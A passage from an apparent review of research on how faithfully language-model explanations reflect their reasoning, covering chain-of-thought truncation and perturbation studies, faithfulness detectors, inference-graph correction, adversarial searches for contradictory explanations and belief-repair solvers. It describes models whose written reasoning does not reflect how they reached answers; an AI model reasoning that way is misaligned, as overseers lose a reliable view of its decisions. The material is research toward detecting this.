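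The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often settled on one or more other answers and then dropped them. The text after the boundary still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but the answer the model gave when forced to answer hardly changed.

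To test the two parts separately, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives, altered before the boundary | Answer survives, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The part before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier part, the model saw no later text that it could have used to correct the numbers. Altering half the numbers in the later part still changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this part has little to no influence. The later part may have no effect when it agrees with the earlier part but mislead the model when it disagrees.

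In shorter chains from smaller models, the steps that matter most come later. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic puzzles and school arithmetic. They damaged one step, removed everything after it, and measured the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival. If c is the lead with the intact chain and d the lead with the damaged one, their score is

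100 × (c − d) / |c|.

A lead that shrinks from 4 to 1 gives 75, and one that grows from 4 to 6 gives −50. A negative value means the damage made the model more confident in the correct answer.

In arithmetic, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder both scored above 96. On the logic puzzles, Llama averaged 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6. Gemma 2 averaged −52.5, even though it solved 99% of the puzzles. Gemma could evidently solve them without its written steps, and the steps may have hindered it.

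Damaging a step had the greatest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and Ye and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little or nothing. In arithmetic, however, this point was the fifth of six steps, so only one step came later. Each score also combines the effect of damaging a step with the effect of losing all the steps after it. The result is therefore better evidence that some models depend on their chains than that the dependence ends at this point.

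### Do hard problems force a model to use its steps?

METR's point about difficult clues should apply to hard problems in general. If a model must write out steps to solve a problem, those steps cannot be just a justification for an answer it already had. Unfaithfulness should therefore be less of a worry on hard problems than on easy ones like 36 + 59.

Dependence on a written chain of thought was often greatest in models that could use one and still needed it. Lanham and colleagues found the most dependence on algebra and logic, the two tasks with the lowest accuracy without a chain. To vary difficulty directly, they also had models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The chain changed the answer less often on the easier sums, and less often in larger models. On seven of their eight main tasks, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175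 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little or nothing from writing out steps, probably because they could not yet reason well enough in text. A more capable model may answer the same question without needing its steps, so a result about dependence does not carry over from one model to its successor.

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in *Reasoning Theater* suggests the same thing, though much more clearly for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Models are usually weaker in languages with less training data, so one would also expect them to depend more on the written steps in those languages. *The Reliance Hypothesis* claims this pattern, but its estimates are small, and their sign changes depending on whether the chain is cut short or mistakes are inserted into it.

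Scalena and colleagues disagree in part. They found that model family affected where the answer settled more than difficulty did. Their selection of cases may explain some of this. They kept only chains that clearly improved the output and dropped every case in which the model was right without one. This removed the easiest problems, so difficulty could have less effect among those that remained.

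Their results also limit the argument, because even on problems that Gemma 4 could not solve without written steps, most of its text came after the answer had settled. The model must use some part of the chain on such problems, but a reader cannot tell which part from the difficulty of the problem. The part it uses may not be a true account either, since even wrong or meaningless steps can sometimes raise accuracy.

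A model's answer can also depend on its written steps when those steps barely improve accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain of thought often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only one point. The model was using its reasoning, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

### Comparing the text with internal activity

One way to check whether an explanation matches what happens inside the model is to test, within the network, whether the concepts it mentions influence the prediction. If a model's explanation is that the pillow's softness saved the glass, researchers would look for the internal pattern that represents softness, suppress it, and see whether the answer changes. Like making the model forget a step, this intervenes on the model, but it alters the model's activity during one answer without changing its weights.

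Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare two kinds of dependence between steps. They first draw a graph of the chain that links each step to the earlier steps it logically needs. Then they estimate how much the model's prediction of each step actually depends on those steps, and how much on others. If D₁ is the dependence on other steps and D₂ the dependence on the supporting ones, the unfaithful share is

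D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

Suppose the answer to the television question needs only the two percentages, and the model gets 1.5 units of information from them and 0.5 from an unrelated remark earlier in the chain. The unfaithful share for the answer is then 0.5 out of 2, or 0.25. In mathematics and questions that require several facts, a higher share went with greater uncertainty but had little or no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. The measure uses the model's probabilities, not its internal activity. It also depends on having the right graph, because a remark that seems unrelated may give the model a useful fact that the graph leaves out.

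*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that reads the model's internal activity directly. It translates each layer's activity into words that the activity makes the model more likely to write. It then compares faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and picks out words that fit the faithful ones better, such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier labels each chain as faithful or unfaithful based on which of these words are strongly represented, where in the network and the chain this happens, and how the pattern changes as the reasoning proceeds.

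The same paper describes related work that uses graphs of the model's internal computation. Zhao and colleagues (2026) build such a graph for each step and use its structure to detect errors in the reasoning, not unfaithfulness. Another method comes closer to detecting unfaithfulness by comparing the internal graph with one built from the written text.

### How well detectors work on single cases

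*FaithCoT-Bench* makes it possible to compare detectors on individual chains of thought. Wang and colleagues used a version with 1,304 chains from four models. Experts had labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains it classifies correctly. Guessing would give 0.50.

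| Detector | Algebra | Logic | Misconceptions | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Language model as judge | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Probe of the chain's last word piece | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| VERITAS | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

VERITAS is the best of these on all four sets, with an average of 0.72. The judge had only 7 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, so its poor results are weak evidence of what a stronger judge could do.

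The VERITAS figures are also hard to interpret as evidence about the models that wrote the chains. The researchers fed each chain to Qwen3-4B, which had written none of them, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the text. VERITAS may therefore detect features of the text, such as how closely the reasoning sticks to the question. Detecting these features can be useful, but it does not show how the original model reached its answer. The experts who labelled the chains had no direct record of that process either, so a perfect score would mean only that VERITAS agreed with their judgement.

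An average of 0.72 is too low to judge individual chains. About 29% of the chains in the benchmark are unfaithful. If a detector correctly classifies 72% of each kind, then among 100 chains it will flag about 21 of the 29 unfaithful ones and about 20 of the 71 faithful ones, so roughly half its warnings will be false. An auditor could use it to choose which chains to examine first, but would need other evidence before calling any one of them unfaithful.

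## Repeated and misplaced nodes in generated inference graphs

Readers can spot some faults in an explanation without knowing what happened inside the model. For example, an inference graph should contain pairs of opposite events, so a graph is faulty if both events in a pair are the same. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues found this fault in most of the graphs they generated in 2021, and MERCURIE, their system for correcting explanations, mainly repairs this fault.

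### The eight nodes

The graph has four kinds of node, each in two opposite versions. For the glass that fell and the hypothesis that it broke, a good graph might look like this:

| Node | Role | Glass example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualizer C+ | Background that makes the new fact more likely | The glass stood on a bedside table |
| Contextualizer C− | Background that makes the new fact less likely | The glass stood on a kitchen counter |
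| Situation S | The new fact | It lands on a pillow |
| Situation S− | An opposite situation | It lands on a stone floor |
| Mediator M+ | A step towards the hypothesis | It takes a hard knock |
| Mediator M− | A step away from the hypothesis | The landing is soft |
| Hypothesis H+ | The stronger outcome | The glass is more likely to break |
| Hypothesis H− | The weaker outcome | The glass is less likely to break |

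The bedside table helps the pillow landing, and the kitchen counter hurts it. The pillow helps the soft landing and hurts the hard knock. The stone floor hurts the soft landing. The soft landing helps H− and hurts H+, and the hard knock does the reverse.

Suppose the generator writes "It lands on a pillow" in S− as well. The edges don't change, so in this graph the pillow both helps and hurts the soft landing. The graph also loses the stone floor, and with it the comparison that shows why the surface matters.

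Madaan and colleagues adapted the idea from Pollock, but in his *Justification and Defeat* the nodes correspond to inferences, and separate links record which of them defeat others. Pollock also distinguished two kinds of attack. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. A critic can deny that the lawn is wet, or can point out that the sprinkler ran overnight, which does not dispute the premise but blocks the inference to the conclusion. The pillow is like the sprinkler, since the glass did fall but may well not have broken. The eight-node graph cannot directly represent an attack on an inference, so the pillow has to appear as an event that makes other events more or less likely.

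### From natural processes to everyday situations

The eight-node layout comes from *WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019), a set of "what if" questions about processes such as beach erosion, volcanic eruptions and the working of a flashlight. Crowd workers built the graphs by answering five questions about a passage, three of which involved an opposite. For the volcano, the worker first names a change and its effect, such as a winter storm that keeps the magma cool and so leads to fewer eruptions. The worker then gives effects of the opposite of a winter storm, changes that would produce the opposite of cool magma, events that could cause a winter storm, and events that could cause its opposite.

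The workers made 2,107 graphs for only 379 passages, an average of five or six per passage. In *Could you give me a hint?*, Madaan and colleagues used about 1,500 of these graphs to train T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters. Given the passage, the situation and the two hypothesis nodes, the model had to write out the whole graph as text.

They then applied the trained model to defeasible questions without further training. They used the premise as the passage and the new fact as the situation, and put "less" and "more" in front of the hypothesis to form the two outcomes. In the glass example, the model had to generate its graph from "The drinking glass fell", although it was trained on passages that explain a process over several sentences.

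On WIQA passages held back from training, the model's edges matched those of the reference graph 97.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, because there are only two possible layouts. The wording of the nodes scored 50.9 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. But three of the eight nodes were already in the input, and copying them would be enough to score 37.5. If the model copied those three perfectly, the five nodes it had to invent averaged about 21. This suggests that the model had learned the layout much better than the content, though low overlap doesn't prove that the content was wrong, because many different events can fit a node.

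### Why the nodes repeat

Madaan and colleagues report in the MERCURIE paper that two people inspected 100 of the graphs generated for defeasible questions. Every graph had the correct layout, but 70% contained repeated nodes. *Could you give me a hint?* had reported a share of about 46%, but that figure covers only contextualizers and mediators.

Change of domain is one possible cause. The MERCURIE paper calls the narrow focus of WIQA the main challenge in learning from it, but does not test whether this causes repetition. One could test this by counting repeated nodes in graphs that the same model generates for new WIQA passages. If they were just as common there, the change of domain could not be the main problem. The rates for the three sets of defeasible questions (72%, 73% and 75%) are almost the same despite their different subjects, but this does not rule out the change of domain,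 because all three sets differ greatly from WIQA topics such as volcanoes and erosion.

Another possible cause is that some nodes are hard to tell apart. Opposite events often differ by a single word, as with "more minerals" and "less minerals", so a model can easily write the same phrase twice. In *Think about it!*, Madaan and colleagues also observe that S− often repeats C−. They suggest that this is because both nodes affect the rest of the graph similarly, but did not test this explanation.

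The training data may also have taught the model to repeat itself. *Could you give me a hint?* prints a training graph about photosynthesis in which "less root system" appears both as background that works against the absorption of minerals and as an alternative to that absorption. The worker's answers are reasonable, because poor roots fit both roles. If such graphs are common in WIQA, some of the model's repetition is imitation, but one example cannot show how common they are.

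A bias towards events that happen could also contribute. *Think about it!* conjectures that language models are better at writing that one event leads to another than that it leads to less of another. The paper offers this to explain why the system relied less on graphs when the answer was "weakens", and leaves it for future work. The same bias could explain repetition, since a model that has trouble describing the absence of an event, such as a hard knock, might repeat an event it has already written. The experiments did not test this.

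Which events belong in the mediators depends on whether the situation helps or hurts the hypothesis, but the generator's input does not include this answer. Madaan and colleagues came closest to testing a cause when they added it to the input, and repetitions fell by 13%. The missing answer therefore seems to explain some of the problem, but not most of it.

### How MERCURIE repairs a graph

The answer is exactly what the system has to predict, so it cannot be part of the input for a new question. MERCURIE uses it only to prepare training examples for a separate model that rewrites faulty graphs:

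1. A rule-based detector compares the words in the nodes and reports overlaps, with a safeguard against false matches caused by negation. For one graph its report was that C− and C+ overlap, and so do S and S−. It identifies the problem but does not propose new wording.
2. The original generator draws a graph for each training question. A second T5-11B generator, which also receives the answer, draws another for the same question.
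3. The detector checks both graphs. If it finds repetition only in the original generator's graph, the pair becomes a training example, with the other graph as the target. Pairs in which both graphs are clean also stay, with the comment "No issues, looks good". The system discards all other pairs.
4. A third T5-11B model, the corrector, learns to produce the target from the question, the faulty graph and the detector's comment.
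5. For a new question, the original generator draws a graph, the detector comments on it and the corrector rewrites it. The published algorithm repeats the last two steps until the detector has nothing left to report.

For the faulty glass graph, the detector would report that S and S− overlap. The corrector would then have to generate a different surface itself, because the comment doesn't include a stone floor.

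The reported results cannot come from running this loop to its end, since almost half the corrected graphs still contained repetition. The paper's description of the trained system mentions a single correction, which fits the results better. The published loop also has no limit on attempts, so it would never finish on a graph the corrector could not fix.

### What the repair achieved

Madaan and colleagues measured repetition before and after correction. They also added the nodes' text to each question and trained RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, to choose between "strengthens" and "weakens".

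| | ATOMIC | SNLI | SOCIAL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated nodes per graph, raw | 2.05 | 2.09 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| Repeated nodes per graph, corrected | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Graphs with repetition, raw | 72% | 73% | 75% | 73.3% |
| Graphs with repetition, corrected | 48% | 46% | 49% | 47.6% |
| Accuracy without a graph | 78.3% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 82.03% |
| Accuracy with raw graphs | 78.8% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 82.53% |
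| Accuracy with corrected graphs | 79.5% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 83.26% |

The paper describes the first result as 40% fewer inconsistencies, where "inconsistency" means only that nodes repeat each other. Madaan and colleagues assumed that the edges were fixed, and did not comment on them or use them to answer the questions. A graph could therefore count as consistent even if its events made no sense together.

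Graphs with any repetition had an average of about 2.9 repeated nodes before correction (2.11 / 0.733) and 2.6 afterwards (1.25 / 0.476). So the corrector seems to have removed all the repetition from some graphs and left many others almost as repetitive as before.

The same detector selected the training examples, commented on new graphs and, apparently, counted the remaining repetitions, so the corrector learned to satisfy the rule used to measure its success. A detector that compares words would probably not recognize that "the landing is soft" and "it comes down gently" mean the same thing. It would also accept "It lands on a duvet" as the opposite of "It lands on a pillow". Having people count how many corrected graphs had the right event in every position would give better evidence.

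The experiment shows that a model can use short comments in ordinary language, but the detector generated these comments, so the results may not extend to the vague or mistaken ones that real users might write.

The paper slightly overstates its gains in accuracy. It reports a gain of at least 1.2 points in every domain, but its results show 1.2 for ATOMIC, 1.5 for SNLI and 1.0 for SOCIAL. The average gain is about 1.2 points, of which about 0.5 came from adding raw graphs and 0.7 from correcting them. When the researchers later used a more elaborate network to process the graphs, the benefit of correction on SOCIAL was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

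The gain may have a cause other than reduced repetition. The corrector was trained on graphs generated by a model that was given the answer, so it may have learned to write graphs that reveal its own prediction. The small classifier could then have benefited from the prediction of an 11-billion-parameter model, whether or not the nodes were distinct. To test this, one could train a corrector on graphs that are equally free of repetition but were generated without the answer.

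The corrected graphs still had repeated nodes and other faults. In *Think about it!*, Madaan and colleagues examined 50 questions that a system using corrected graphs got wrong but the earlier model without graphs had got right. Nodes were repeated in 20% of cases. In 34%, the mediators were wrong or uninformative, sometimes because the new fact leads so directly to the outcome that there is hardly any intermediate event to name. Another 4% of the graphs were off topic, including one that treated an ornamental water fountain as a natural spring. The remaining 42% were good graphs that the system mostly did not use.

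### Errors in graphs from current models

T5-11B is an old model that had to be trained for this one task, so the 73% figure should not be applied to current models. Researchers now usually describe the graph they want in a prompt, and recent studies measure other kinds of error.

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested causal graphs written by Qwen3.5-27B. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim, for example that A and C have a common effect. Several causal graphs usually fit the facts, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. The model therefore writes a summary graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every possible graph and a plain line where it varies. An algorithm can derive the correct summary from the facts, so the researchers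 could check each graph exactly.

The model's graph matched the correct one in 75.9% of cases, and 18.4% of its graphs were inconsistent. Inconsistency is defined more strictly here than in MERCURIE, and includes contradictory entries and sets of arrows that do not fit any valid causal graph. Forcing the model to use a fixed format raised the share of problems with a usable graph from 74.5% to 97.2%. But the share of usable graphs that were valid stayed at about 80%, so, as with T5-11B, correct form did not ensure correct content.

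Answers were correct 97.2% of the time when the graph was exactly right, 93.9% when it was consistent but wrong, and 91.1% when it was inconsistent. A model could score 84.5% on these problems by always answering "no", so a high score doesn't necessarily show much understanding.

Repairing the graphs may help less than these differences suggest. In a more direct test on 128 problems, Sun and colleagues replaced the model's graphs with correct ones while still showing it the original facts. Accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.9%, but the whole gain came from six problems for which the model had produced no usable graph. No answers changed on the other 122. Hard problems probably lead to both bad graphs and wrong answers, which would explain why the two occur together.

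The model is also less likely to follow a bad graph when it has the original facts. When given only the graph and the claim, it reversed its answer in 90% of cases after the graph was replaced with a valid one that implied the opposite answer. When the input also included the facts, which contradicted the new graph, it did so in 28% of cases. Repairing a graph should therefore matter most when whoever uses it cannot check it against the original question.

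The edges, which MERCURIE did not change, are another source of error. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair of variables in six published causal graphs. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of pairs connected only indirectly, 36.0% of pairs with cause and effect reversed, and 28.2% of other pairs without a direct link. They reported at least 80% confidence in more than four fifths of their mistakes on indirect and reversed pairs.

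In the glass example, mistaking an indirect connection for a direct one would add an arrow straight from the pillow to the glass staying whole, which makes the soft landing look unnecessary. Larger models did better on most of the graphs but no better on the largest, which has 186 variables. But the models judged one pair of variables at a time with little room to reason, so these rates may not apply to a model that draws a whole graph after reasoning at length.

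### Checking and repairing graphs now

Some current systems prevent such errors with rules instead of asking a model to find them afterwards. Pirozelli and colleagues use a language model to turn written arguments into graphs in steps. One step merges statements that repeat each other or belong to the same line of reasoning. Another removes a direct link between two statements if the graph already connects them through others. Both rules would be hard to apply to the eight-node graph. Merging S with S− would leave an empty position, and removing direct links can delete real effects, because one event may affect another both directly and through a third.

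Other systems use a language model as the reviewer. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on 112 human-annotated argument graphs. They planted four kinds of defect: a missing entry, a duplicate identifier, a link to a statement that did not exist, and a circle of statements supporting one another. Depending on the defect, the model caught 93% to 100% of them in all three attempts. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between attempts for 6.2% of the correct graphs. An ordinary program detects all four defects without such errors, in about a millisecond instead of nearly three seconds.

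The false alarms are a particular concern for defeasible reasoning because they were more common in graphs that contained an exception (13.8%, compared with 5.6% in the others). This was partly because the reviewer mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. In a repair loop like MERCURIE's, such a reviewer would send about one in ten correct graphs back for rewriting, and each rewrite could introduce a new error.

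Bąba and Chudziak also had the same model fill in details of the human-made graphs. The model always used a permitted value when an entry had a fixed list of them. The type of each argument was also supposed to come from an established list, but the instructions mentioned this only informally, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained at least one label that was not a real type. Giving the model the list would let a program catch such labels, but the program could not check whether a permitted label was the right one.

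Programs can therefore check identifiers, links and permitted values, but they cannot reliably tell whether two differently worded nodes describe the same event, which still takes a person or a language model. The planted defects were all ones a program can find, so the reviewer's high detection rate does not show that it would notice a duvet in place of a stone floor. Neither study had a model repair its own graphs. Sun and colleagues propose this as a next step, and Bąba and Chudziak have not yet measured how their checks would affect a complete cycle of drawing, reviewing and rewriting.

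## Contradictions among a model's statements and how they are repaired

The nodes of an inference graph are possibilities, so a hard knock and a soft landing can stand side by side in it. A written explanation asserts its statements, and there the same pair is a contradiction. A search for repeated wording, such as MERCURIE's, would miss it. There are three kinds of contradiction to look for:

- Two statements in one explanation clash. The model writes that the pillow made the landing soft, and two sentences later that the glass took a hard knock.
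- The explanation clashes with the answer. The model explains that the pillow saved the glass, then says that the pillow makes it more likely that the glass broke.
- Explanations for different inputs clash. Asked whether the glass broke, the model writes that pillows cushion falls. Asked whether anyone needs to sweep up, it writes that they don't.

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) manually checked 100 GPT-3 answers in *Maieutic Prompting*. In a considerable number of cases, the explanation did not lead to the answer. GPT-3 also gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation, and it sometimes called its own explanation false when asked whether it was true.

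### Provoking contradictions

A reader can find the first two kinds in a single response. Finding the third requires a second input for which the model generates a statement that contradicts one it generated for the first input. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues automated this search in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019). They used the e-SNLI task, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the first sentence fixed so that both explanations would be about the same scene, because "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" are compatible if they describe different scenes.

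1. The model reads that a man is snowboarding in midair and has to judge whether he is outside in the snow. It says yes and explains that snowboarding is done outside.
2. A program writes sentences that contradict this explanation, by deleting "not" or by recasting the explanation in a form typical of another label. One such sentence is that snowboarding is not done outside.
3. A second network, which the researchers trained to work backwards from explanations, proposes a question that might draw out the contradictory sentence. Here it proposes "The guy is outside."
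4. The original model answers the new question. The attempt succeeds only if its explanation matches one of the contradictory sentences word for word, as it did in this case.

The attack produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items. In a sample of 100, people found 82% of the new questions realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or 4.51% of the number of test items. The attack used the model from the e-SNLI study whose label depends only on the explanation, so some of its explanations contradicted one another even though they fully determined its answers.

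In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) improved the second step. Their program also adds "not", swaps adjectives and adverbs for their opposites, and replaces a final noun with an unrelated one. It takes the opposites and unrelated nouns from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. On one model, WT5-base, the older attack found contradictions for 2.19% of e-SNLI items in ten days, while the new one found them for 12.88% in 40 minutes. In one pair, the model wrote that a dirt bike is a motorbike, and then that it is not.

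The measured rate thus depends heavily on how well the attack searches, and a low rate may only mean that the search was poor. Both attacks also require exact matches, so they miss contradictions that are worded differently.

Jang and colleagues then tried to prevent contradictions by adding related ConceptNet facts to each question, such as "a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle." The table shows the share of items on which their attack succeeded. Cos-E is a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

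| Model | Task | Without added facts | With added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE | Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base | Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.84% |

The facts reduced contradictions in every case, but for the model with the most contradictions the reduction was small and not statistically significant. About 20% of the contradictions that remained were new. More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On Cos-E, people rated WT5-base's explanations higher than CAGE's, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often against WT5-base.

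Two explanations can contradict each other even if both are faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same picture and mentions a dog in one explanation but denies it in the other. If the model detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, both explanations would be faithful, and the fault would lie in how the model processes pictures. The labelling instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* allow a faithful chain of thought to contain logical errors, but they also list contradictions among the signs of an unfaithful one. A labeller who follows the second rule will count a contradiction against an explanation even when it accurately reports confused reasoning.

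Researchers have since adapted the use of a second question to newer models. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) has a model explain how its correction fixes a faulty program, then alters the program and asks how the same correction would fix the altered version. Because the correction stays the same, a contradiction is more likely to concern the original claim than a new one.

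*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2026) tested how three Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and a smaller Ministral model explain why a text is or isn't toxic. The models gave plausible explanations in response to simple prompts, but gave inconsistent and irrelevant responses when asked how the individual reasons related to one another and to the verdict. A plausible first explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain how its reasons support its verdict.

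### Repair by constraint solving

Finding a contradiction doesn't show which statement to give up. One approach is to give up whatever the model is least sure of. A system first has the model generate statements that bear on the question, and scores the model's confidence in each. It then adds implications between the statements, also with weights, and looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" that violates the least total weight. If w_c is the weight of a statement or implication c, the cost of an assignment a is

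cost(a) = Σ w_c · v_c(a),

where v_c(a) is 1 if a violates c and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the glass fell on a pillow and stayed whole, but the model believes, with weight 0.6, that it broke. It also believes "it fell on a pillow" with weight 0.95 and "if it fell on a pillow, it did not break" with weight 0.8. There are four possible assignments:

| It broke | It fell on a pillow | Violated | Cost if "it broke" has weight 0.6 | Cost if it has weight 0.85 |
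|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | The rule | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False | True | "It broke" | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| True | False | "It fell on a pillow" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False | False | Both statements | 1.55 | 1.80 |

Giving up any one of the three claims removes the contradiction, so the solver gives up the one with the lowest weight. If "it broke" has a weight of 0.6, the solver drops it, which is correct. If it has a weight of 0.85, the solver keeps this false statement and gives up the true rule. The two cases differ only in the model's confidence in the false statement.

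Weights suit defeasible reasoning partly because a solver can violate a rule for one glass and still apply it to the next, much as a person who hears of an exception still believes that pillows usually protect glasses.

### What repair did for consistency and accuracy

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a memory and a solver to a question-answering model. The model answered yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and the solver could reverse its answers. On its own, the model said yes much too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One false statement it accepted was that a poodle is a bathroom. When the model claimed that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine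 is a tree.

The researchers measured consistency as the share of rules that the answers obeyed, counting only rules whose condition the system accepted. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the two percentages above into one score. With the solver, consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 69.3 to 85.8.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the rules came from people, not the model. The researchers selected them from ConceptNet and another database and checked many by hand. They also used the same rules to derive most of the reference answers from a smaller number of hand-labelled ones, which gives a system that obeys the rules an advantage on the test.

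Maieutic Prompting, the system by Jung and colleagues, takes its statements from the model. It has GPT-3 complete both "True, because" and "False, because", then treats each explanation as a new question and does the same again. It keeps only branches that end in a statement on which GPT-3 is stable, meaning that it accepts the statement and rejects the negation, or the reverse. If p is the probability that GPT-3 calls the statement true and q the probability that it calls the negation true, the weight is

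(p − q) / (p + q).

If GPT-3 assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a pillow is soft" and 0.3 to "it is wrong to say that a pillow is soft", the weight is 0.5. If it assigns both the same probability, even one as high as 0.9, the weight is 0. In the main experiments, a separate small model judged which statements supported or contradicted each other.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) went further with REFLEX, a system that takes its rules from the language model as well. The model generates explanations for each possible answer, then explanations for those explanations, and the system checks whether the model accepts each statement and each step. In one example, the model accepted that spiders give live birth, with more confidence than it gave the same claim about giraffes. It also accepted that spiders do not give live birth, and the solver resolved the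 contradiction by dropping the false statement. The graphs of statements and steps for real questions have over 350 nodes per question.

| System | Source of the rules | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Databases, with checks by people | 72.5% to 96.0% | F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 |
| Maieutic Prompting | GPT-3's explanations and a separate model | No separate score in the main results | 58.1% to 72.5%, 54.1% to 69.5% and 60.3% to 85.2% on three sets of questions |
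| REFLEX | The language model itself | Up 8 to 11 points | No overall loss |

The figures for Maieutic Prompting compare it with asking GPT-3 directly. On the third set, it scored about 10 points higher than the best other prompting method, which reached 75.4%.

REFLEX shows that consistency can improve without making answers more accurate. This may be because its rules come from the same model that makes the mistakes, whereas BeliefBank used reliable rules from outside the model and Maieutic Prompting used aMODEL trained on human labels. But the three systems used different language models and questions, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

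BeliefBank also offers some evidence that correction by people helps. In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised final accuracy and consistency by 2 points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

### ARGUS and the cheapest change of argument

Xiao and Li (2026), in *ARGUS*, deal with explanations that new evidence has made inconsistent. They represent an explanation as an abstract argumentation framework, a format that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced. It consists of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. Take two arguments about the glass:

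- A: The glass broke, because falling glasses break.
- B: It landed on a pillow, so the usual rule does not apply.

B attacks A. The most cautious way to decide between arguments is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted ones attack, then accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and so on. The resulting set of accepted arguments is called the grounded extension. Here it contains B but not A. Suppose somebody then reports C, that the pillow had slid off before the glass came down. C attacks B and nothing attacks C, so C is accepted, B is rejected, and A is accepted again.

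If two arguments attack each other, as when two witnesses disagree about where the glass landed, the grounded extension contains neither. A preferred extension is a maximal set of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter every attack from outside. In the witness example there are two preferred extensions, each containing one witness's argument. A stable extension must also attack every argument it leaves out. Under skeptical stable semantics, an argument is accepted only if it belongs to every stable extension.

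ARGUS takes an argument and the status it should have, then computes the set of edits with the lowest total weight that gives it this status. Suppose someone has seen the glass whole, so A should be out, but C has just brought it back in. ARGUS could delete C's attack on B, or it could add D, that the floor had a thick carpet, which attacks A. If deleting an attack has a weight of 2 and adding an argument with its attack has a weight of 1, ARGUS chooses the second repair. These weights don't depend on whether there was a carpet. Somebody also has to choose the right status for A, because if the glass did break, the same procedure would produce an equally coherent defence of the wrong conclusion.

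Xiao and Li prove that the repairs obey adapted versions of the AGM postulates, standard principles for revising beliefs rationally. The difficulty of finding a repair depends on the type of extension. For the grounded extension, the time needed grows only moderately with the number of arguments. For preferred and stable extensions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and skeptical stable semantics is believed to be harder still. They use an approximation for larger frameworks.

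ARGUS was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and FEVER, a collection of claims to check. Compared with the best earlier argumentation system, it improved faithfulness by 10.3% and contestability, roughly how well a user can challenge an answer, by 14.5%, both in relative terms. It also needed fewer edits than the other systems that repair explanations. Rapberger and Ulbricht had already studied the repair of argumentation frameworks in *Repairing Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2024), for sets of knowledge in which no assumption is acceptable. ARGUS is new in applying such repair to models' self-explanations.

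### Checking reasoning with logic

A solver can also check a chain of thought one step at a time. Neuro-symbolic systems do this by having a language model translate the text into logical formulas, which the solver then tests.

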